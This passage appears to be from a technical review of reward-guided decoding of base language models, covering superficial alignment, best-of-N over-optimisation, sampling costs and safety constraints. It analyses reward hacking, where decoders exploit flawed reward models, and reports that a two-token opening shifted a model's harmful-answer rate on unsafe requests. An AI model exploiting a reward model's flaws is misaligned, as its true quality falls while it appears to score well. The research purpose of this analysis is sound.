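However, the method always gives the base model that beginning. At position 50, the base model sees 49 tokens written by the post-trained model, but when it writes alone it must produce them itself. If the models agreed on the top token independently at each position with probability 77.7%, greedy decoding from the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens about 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because early tokens differ more. Counting positions also gives every token the same weight, although changing "can" to "cannot" may reverse an answer.

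Nudging relies on the base model's uncertainty, and Fei and colleagues measured how well that uncertainty predicts these disagreements. On school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-2-70B disagreed with the chat version over 90% of the time when it gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1. Only 11% of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included more than 80% of the shifted positions.

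Later training for reasoning produces a similar pattern. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning with GRPO changed fewer positions. The paper suggests that much of the shift from fine-tuning concerns content and presentation as well as reasoning.

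### Two tokens that change the answer

The strongest evidence that openings matter comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026), which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, their next-token distributions differed most at the first two positions and stayed close afterwards.

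The researchers then fixed the first two tokens of the base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". This opening raised Math500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning had increased the probability of these openings from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen.

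Olmo-3-7B scored 70.4% on Math500 with EBD, so a fixed opening may do as well as reward-guided search for this model. The comparison is loose because the answers with the fixed opening averaged 6,700 tokens, while EBD allowed at most 3,072. Recording how EBD's starting drafts and final answers begin could show whether the reward model mostly selects drafts with good openings. If it does, a method that uses much less compute could produce the same effect.

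The openings work because of the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining data. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the midtraining, answers that opened with "Chicken" scored 37.2% on Math500, up from 2.4% without the replacement. This supports the concern that decoding may bring out what Olmo learned in midtraining. None of the openings they tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Their trained models had also gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and post-training with several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

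### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed in 2023 alongside a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a decoder should be able to recover most post-trained behaviour from a frozen base model.

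*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) measured the similarity of two answers by reducing each to its set of word stems and dividing the number of stems they shared by the number that appeared in either. On open-ended questions, different answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34. With the right prompt, the base model's answers reached 0.33 when compared with the chat model's. On a set of controversial questions, the similarity was 0.36 among the chat model's answers and 0.31 between the base model's and the chat model's.

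The prompt that achieved this included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. The result shows that the base model can write such an answer when given a rough outline of its content, but not that it would produce that content unaided. Researchers could use the same measure to compare the post-trained model's answers with those from EBD, which needs no such summary. Direct decoding would serve as the lower reference and the post-trained model's similarity to itself as the upper one.

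*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) offers more support with a method that stores the superficial part of post-training in a small add-on component. Attaching this component to a model that had lost its safety training restored 88% of the effect without lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test.

The hypothesis has been hard to settle because its terms are vague. Some critics take it to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and point out that on many tasks it keeps improving. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that allows measurement. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that performance:

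C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any prompts, data or extra weights it contains, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once the model is available. The exact minimum length can't be computed, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. Some programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong performance. But reaching the best performance from a pretrained model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut the length needed by several orders of magnitude. A pretrained model can therefore have an ability that is hard to reach until post-training.

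EBD is a long program by this standard because its reward model counts towards the length. A reward model with 0.6 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, around 8,000 times the size of a 151-kilobyte program. A shorter program might produce the same results, but EBD's success alone is weak evidence that the missing information is small.

Other work suggests that the hypothesis holds less well for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier studies of chat models suggest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces, if the reward is correct and gives feedback often enough. EBD can't recover such behaviours in practice, because it can only select from the few answers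 that the base model writes.

### Behaviour left unmeasured

The EBD paper's two comparisons leave out much of what distinguishes a post-trained model. For example, they do not measure refusals, which small changes in an answer can greatly affect. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests, it produced harmful answers to 42.4% of them when its answers began with "Okay," and to 0.2% when they began with the opening that had helped in mathematics. A reward model that favours compliance could push EBD towards the first opening, and one trained to penalise harm could push it towards the second.

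The evaluations also don't test honesty. A post-trained model may admit that it doesn't know something or point out a false assumption in a question. A program that checks only the final answer gives no credit for this, and a reward model may score a confident fabrication higher. Consistency over a conversation is also largely untested, since MT-Bench has only one follow-up per question and the correctness correlation treats each question separately.

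Closer resemblance might be a disadvantage for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-trained models were less well calibrated than base models. A decoder that fully imitated those post-trained models would have the same problem.

Post-training also changes how varied the answers are. On the controversial questions, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was 0.17 for the Llama-2-7B base model and 0.36 for the chat version. But the chat version more often presented both sides within a single answer, and it kept most of the useful content of the base model's varied answers. EBD's target also concentrates on high-scoring answers, so repeated runs would probably give less varied text than direct decoding. Whether each answer would cover more viewpoints depends on whether the reward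 model favours that.

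## Errors in the reward model and the cost of sampling

How well reward-guided decoding works depends on how accurate the reward model is and how many answers the decoder can sample. Sampling more answers usually helps at first, but past some point it makes the chosen answers worse because it selects more strongly for a flawed score.

### Over-optimisation under best-of-N

Suppose a base model gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time and a flawed answer 0.1% of the time. Their true quality is 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3. Its scores are therefore right for 99.9% of the base model's answers. The table shows the average result of best-of-N.

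| N | Average reward-model score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

With few draws, the flawed answer almost never appears, and selection mostly finds good answers. With 1,000 draws, it appears 63% of the time, and best-of-N returns it whenever it appears. True quality is then lower than with a single draw even though the reward-model score is still rising, an effect called reward over-optimisation.

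A fixed β limits the problem but doesn't remove it. If the decoder used these scores with β = 3.5, the target distribution would assign the flawed answer a probability of 21%, so even a perfect sampler would return it that often.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for other, proxy reward models. They then optimised answers against these proxies and checked the gold scores. With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, as the output's KL divergence from the original model increased, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then fell.

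Wang and colleagues argue in support of EBD that staying close to the base model reduces the risk of exploiting the reward model. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Such a penalty can keep a decoder from moving too far from the base model, but it may not improve the answers at a given distance.

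The same pattern appears on tasks with checkable answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-N on GSM8K with a general reward model and several language models. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward-model score stayed high. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of decoding methods that includes best-of-N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. Finding that peak requires some information about true quality, so a user with only a reward model can't locate it.

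### How much selection the training data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate harder selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

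K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. No method can choose well among answers the data contain no information about. The best of n normally distributed values with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

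If the amount of data is the limiting factor and gains grow as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these pairs. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains for both best-of-N and reward-tilted sampling.

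The limit shows roughly how demanding EBD's target is. If standardised scores follow a normal distribution, tilting them with β = 3.5 gives a KL divergence of β²/2, or about 6.1. Best-of-N has a divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so it would need roughly 1,240 draws to reach the same value. For the data to support the full gain, about 230 of the reward model's training comparisons would have to be relevant to the prompt. That seems plausible for a common kind of request but less so for an unusual one.

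EBD scores only 16 answers, so it probably stays much closer to the base model than its target distribution does. Best-of-16 has a divergence from the base model of about 1.8. EBD may go somewhat further because it builds on good beginnings, but severe over-optimisation is unlikely at the default settings if scores behave normally. The risk is greater on prompts where the four starting answers score almost the same, because standardisation then makes the tilt much stronger.

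### QAlign against best-of-N

Faria and Smith compared QAlign, a chain sampler, with best-of-N at much larger budgets. In their first experiment, they trained a reward model on correct and incorrect mathematics solutions and used it to guide Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drawing up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate then started to rise while QAlign's kept falling. QAlign's final accuracy was 35% higher, in relative terms, than that of a single answer.

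A repeat of the test used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. Performance dropped more for best-of-N than for majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model. QAlign initially trailed majority voting but matched it with enough computation.

The second experiment used Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations, with a general reward model from the same developers. It also compared a version of Tülu 3 trained on preferences with DPO. The benchmarks included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; MMLU-Redux, which tests academic knowledge; and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow detailed instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question.

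| Method | Average | GSM8K | Math500 | IFEval | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 45.3 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 72.6 | 59.4 | 43.7 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 62.2 | 46.1 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 65.6 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 62.7 | 45.4 |

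At this budget, choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score (best-of-N) did worse on average than a plain majority vote, which does not use the reward model. Best-of-N still beat a single answer, which averaged about 43%.

QAlign has a better average score than the DPO model, but TruthfulQA accounts for about 85% of the difference, and the DPO model scored slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks. Even so, matching a preference-trained model given the same number of samples is a strong result for a method that changes no weights.

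QAlign's target has a fixed β, so more computation brings the samples closer to that target but doesn't push their scores ever higher. This protection works only if β is sensible. Faria and Smith used 128 training questions from GSM8K to choose a value that made the chain accept about half of its proposals.

These results apply only partly to EBD. QAlign takes a vote over its whole chain, and voting alone accounts for much of its advantage over best-of-N, whereas EBD returns a single answer from the end of its chain. The budgets also differ by a factor of about 100, and best-of-N did well against QAlign before best-of-N began to decline. Faria and Smith tested QAlign only on two models that could already follow instructions, not on a raw base model, where a vote could easily favour a common wrong answer or have nothing to count.

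### Rare answers

Even a perfect reward model can't make a decoder return an answer that the base model never writes. The target multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × S), so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Sampling at temperature 1 gives every token some chance, so few answers are impossible, but an answer with probability q takes an average of 1/q independent draws to appear. EBD's length limit rules out some answers completely.

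Rare answers are also where an imperfect reward model can do the most damage. Huang and colleagues measure its error, ε², as the average squared gap between its scores and true quality over answers drawn from the base model. They measure how well the base model covers a better policy with a coefficient C. If that policy always gave one particular answer, to which the base model assigned probability q, C would be 1/q. They prove that, for any decoding algorithm, there are cases in which its true quality falls short of the better policy's by at least

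¼ × √(C × ε²)

For example, suppose the good answer has a probability of 2% and the reward model's average squared error, ε², is 0.01, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The reward model could then be wrong about the good answer by 0.71, because 0.02 × 0.71² is about 0.01. The bound gives a possible shortfall of at least 0.18, and this figure doubles if the good answer is a quarter as likely.

The bound describes the worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better. It still suggests that reward guidance is riskier for base models than for post-trained ones, since good answers are rarer and C is larger. The reward model's error may also be larger, because general reward models usually learn from pairs of answers by assistants, and a base model's continuations are unlike most of those answers.

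Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can't reach the best possible guarantee under realistic coverage, even with a well-chosen N. They propose a rejection-sampling method that limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare answer. This method reaches that guarantee, and its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. In the GSM8K experiment, its accuracy kept rising or levelled off where best-of-N's declined.

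### Sampling accurately from the target

The computation needed to approach the reward-tilted distribution depends heavily on β. Geuter and colleagues give a bound for soft best-of-N, which picks among N draws at random but favours high scores:

KL(target ‖ output) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

V is the variance of exp(β × S) under the base model, divided by its squared mean. If standardised scores follow a normal distribution, V equals exp(β²) − 1. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 then takes about 16 draws at β = 1 and about two million at β = 3.5. Fewer draws may be enough in practice, and a chain that reuses the beginnings of answers could be more efficient, but by this comparison EBD's target is ambitious for a sampler that scores 16 answers.

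Scoring unfinished answers could reduce the cost. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study samplers that write an answer in T steps and can score it after each one. An ideal score for an unfinished answer would equal the average score after one more step, with the base model writing that step. They let ε be the largest relative error in this relationship. In the worst case, the time that any sampler needs to get reasonably close to the target grows at least in proportion to

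(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

Leaving out constant factors, the computation needed to sample a 100-step answer is about 2 when the error ε is 1%, 575 when it is 10%, and over 500 billion when it is 50%. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation grows only as a power of T. Approximate scores can therefore be good enough, but they have to become more accurate as answers get longer.

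EBD scores only complete answers. Zhu and Lu prove a separate worst-case bound for sampling without intermediate scores, and it also grows exponentially with T. Their theory covers only how much computation sampling requires, because it assumes that the score of a finished answer is correct. If the reward model is flawed, a sampler could meet all of their conditions and still produce over-optimised answers, because it would be sampling accurately from a distorted target.

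### Reward models of four sizes

Wang and colleagues tested EBD with reward models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and described the method as robust to reward-model size. The table shows results for two of their three base models. WritingBench scores are out of 10 and the rest are percentages.

| Base model and benchmark | Direct | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math500 | 55.8 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
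| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 22.2 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 62.2 | 47.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingBench | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Math500 | 69.0 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GPQA | 34.3 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 59.8 | 68.9 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, WritingBench | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

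The description fits Math500, where Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with the smallest reward model as with the largest, but not HumanEval, where it solved 20 fewer problems with the largest than with the smallest. That drop removed more than half of EBD's gain.

The smallest reward model gave the best score in six of the eight rows. This is surprising, since larger reward models are usually more accurate. The smallest may be better at judging code, or the result may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues use it for their main results but don't say whether they chose it before or after seeing these scores.

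The choice of reward model affects whether EBD beats power sampling, the paper's central comparison, on the three checkable benchmarks, at least for Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling averaged 62.2%, while EBD averaged 63.2% with the smallest reward model but 58.4%, 58.4% and 60.9% with the larger ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling averaged 51.3%, and EBD beat it with the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter reward models but not with the other two.

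Varying the size of the reward model is also a poor way to test the effect of its errors. Four reward models trained on the same data could share the same mistakes, and Wang and colleagues don't describe how theirs were trained. Their conclusion also mentions robustness across reward-model "families", but the experiments vary only the size. A more direct test would add known errors to the scores, such as a bonus for length, and measure how much true quality drops.

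### Running time

The table gives the average time per question in seconds on A100 graphics processors.

| Base model | Checkable: direct | EBD | Power sampling | Open-ended: direct | EBD | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 80 | 383 | 15 | 540 | 1,372 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 66 | 1,167 | 24 | 654 | 2,295 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 94 | 343 | 9 | 205 | 483 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 12 | 128 | 477 | 21 | 415 | 894 |
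| Olmo-3-7B | 28 | 626 | 1,482 | 29 | 902 | 1,558 |

EBD takes 8 to 22 times as long as direct decoding on checkable tasks and 20 to 35 times as long on open-ended ones. It is 1.7 to 17.6 times faster than the original power sampler, though probably slower than later versions such as Power-SMC.

EBD generates about as much text as ten full answers, which roughly matches most of the times on checkable tasks. The times on open-ended tasks are two to three and a half times higher than this estimate, possibly because EBD's answers are longer than direct ones on these tasks. Reprocessing long prompts could also explain part of the difference.

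The reported times are uncertain. In the experiments on reward-model size, EBD with its default reward model took 107 seconds per question on Math500, 79 on GPQA and 36 on HumanEval for Qwen3-8B-Base. The main table lists 128 seconds, which is higher than all three and so can't be their average, however they are weighted. The times for Qwen2.5-7B have the same problem. The size of the reward model made little difference to the time, which suggests that most of the time is spent generating text.

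Wang and colleagues ran their experiments without the software that most developers use to serve many requests efficiently. It would probably speed up best-of-N more than EBD, because best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, whereas each EBD rewrite can't start until the previous decision is made. With enough hardware, best-of-10 takes about as long as generating one answer, and EBD takes about as long as generating seven.

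How acceptable this extra compute is depends on how often someone uses the model. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training for the Tülu 3 model took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. At two operations per parameter for each token and 500 tokens per answer, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations to generate nine extra answers to a question. After roughly 240,000 questions, the extra sampling would have used as much compute as the DPO training. This comparison leaves out the earlier training on demonstrations, which a raw base model would also need.

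A public service would quickly reach that number, but an evaluation would not. Wang and colleagues suggest using EBD to diagnose pretrained checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that developers compare during training. At the reported speeds, running the three checkable benchmarks once on Qwen3-8B-Base would take about 20 to 30 GPU-hours, versus about three with direct decoding. The EBD experiments include no checkpoints from partway through pretraining, so they don't show whether EBD would rank successive checkpoints more reliably than a good prompt or a few worked examples.

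### The missing best-of-N baseline

Wang and colleagues call best-of-N sampling particularly relevant but don't test it. They object that most independent samples continue the prompt instead of answering it. This is plausible for Llama-3-8B, but less so for the Qwen models, which nearly always try to answer mathematics questions.

Without a best-of-n baseline, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from having a reward model and how much comes from the Metropolis–Hastings steps. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. The 12 rewrites therefore have to add about half a standard deviation to the best of four to match best-of-10, which generates the same amount of text. Best-of-16, which makes the same number of calls to the reward model, would reach 1.77. Reporting the average reward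 of EBD's starting and final answers would show whether the rewrites add enough.

In the paper's search over settings, accuracy stopped improving at 12 rounds, with up to 14 tested, but the largest starting pool, 25 answers, beat the default of four by 2.2 percentage points. An even larger pool might do better. These results don't compare equal amounts of sampling, since the larger pool adds 21 full answers while two more rounds add only about one. The 2.2-point difference is also small enough to be partly chance.

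The search may have used the Math500 test questions, since its accuracy at the default settings exactly equals Qwen3-8B-Base's main Math500 result. All the experiments used the same random seed, so a search on those questions could have reproduced that result exactly. If the paper's unidentified "validation set" were instead a separate set of 500 equally difficult questions, the scores would match exactly only about 3% of the time. Given the HumanEval results, choosing the reward model on test questions could have inflated the scores more than tuning β did.

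### Safety constraints at decoding time

A reward model that favours helpful answers may give high scores to harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues address this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which they released in July 2026. It adds a cost model, trained to score how harmful an answer is, and replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ sets the penalty. The user chooses an acceptable average cost. LARA then samples answers to a small set of prompts and estimates what the average cost would be under the reward-tilted distribution for different values of λ. Because this cost never rises as λ increases, a simple binary search finds the smallest penalty that meets the limit.

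The LARA experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions. For Llama, best-of-N with no penalty gave very harmful answers to prompts from a safety dataset, according to separate reward and cost models. Best-of-N with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. Safe RLHF, which trains the model with the same kind of constraint, did better.

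When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers instead, changing λ made little difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so its ratings may not separate the two qualities. That explanation is reasonable, but the benefit still lacks support from an independent judge. The constraint also applies to the average over many prompts, so individual answers can still be harmful.

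EBD could use the combined score without changing its algorithm, but the calibration would not carry over directly, because LARA sets λ for a fixed β and EBD's standardisation changes the effective β between runs. A user would have to fix the scale of the scores first, or calibrate λ on EBD's outputs. None of the six benchmarks in the EBD paper is designed to measure refusals or harm, so the effect of reward guidance on a base model's safety is unknown even without such a penalty.
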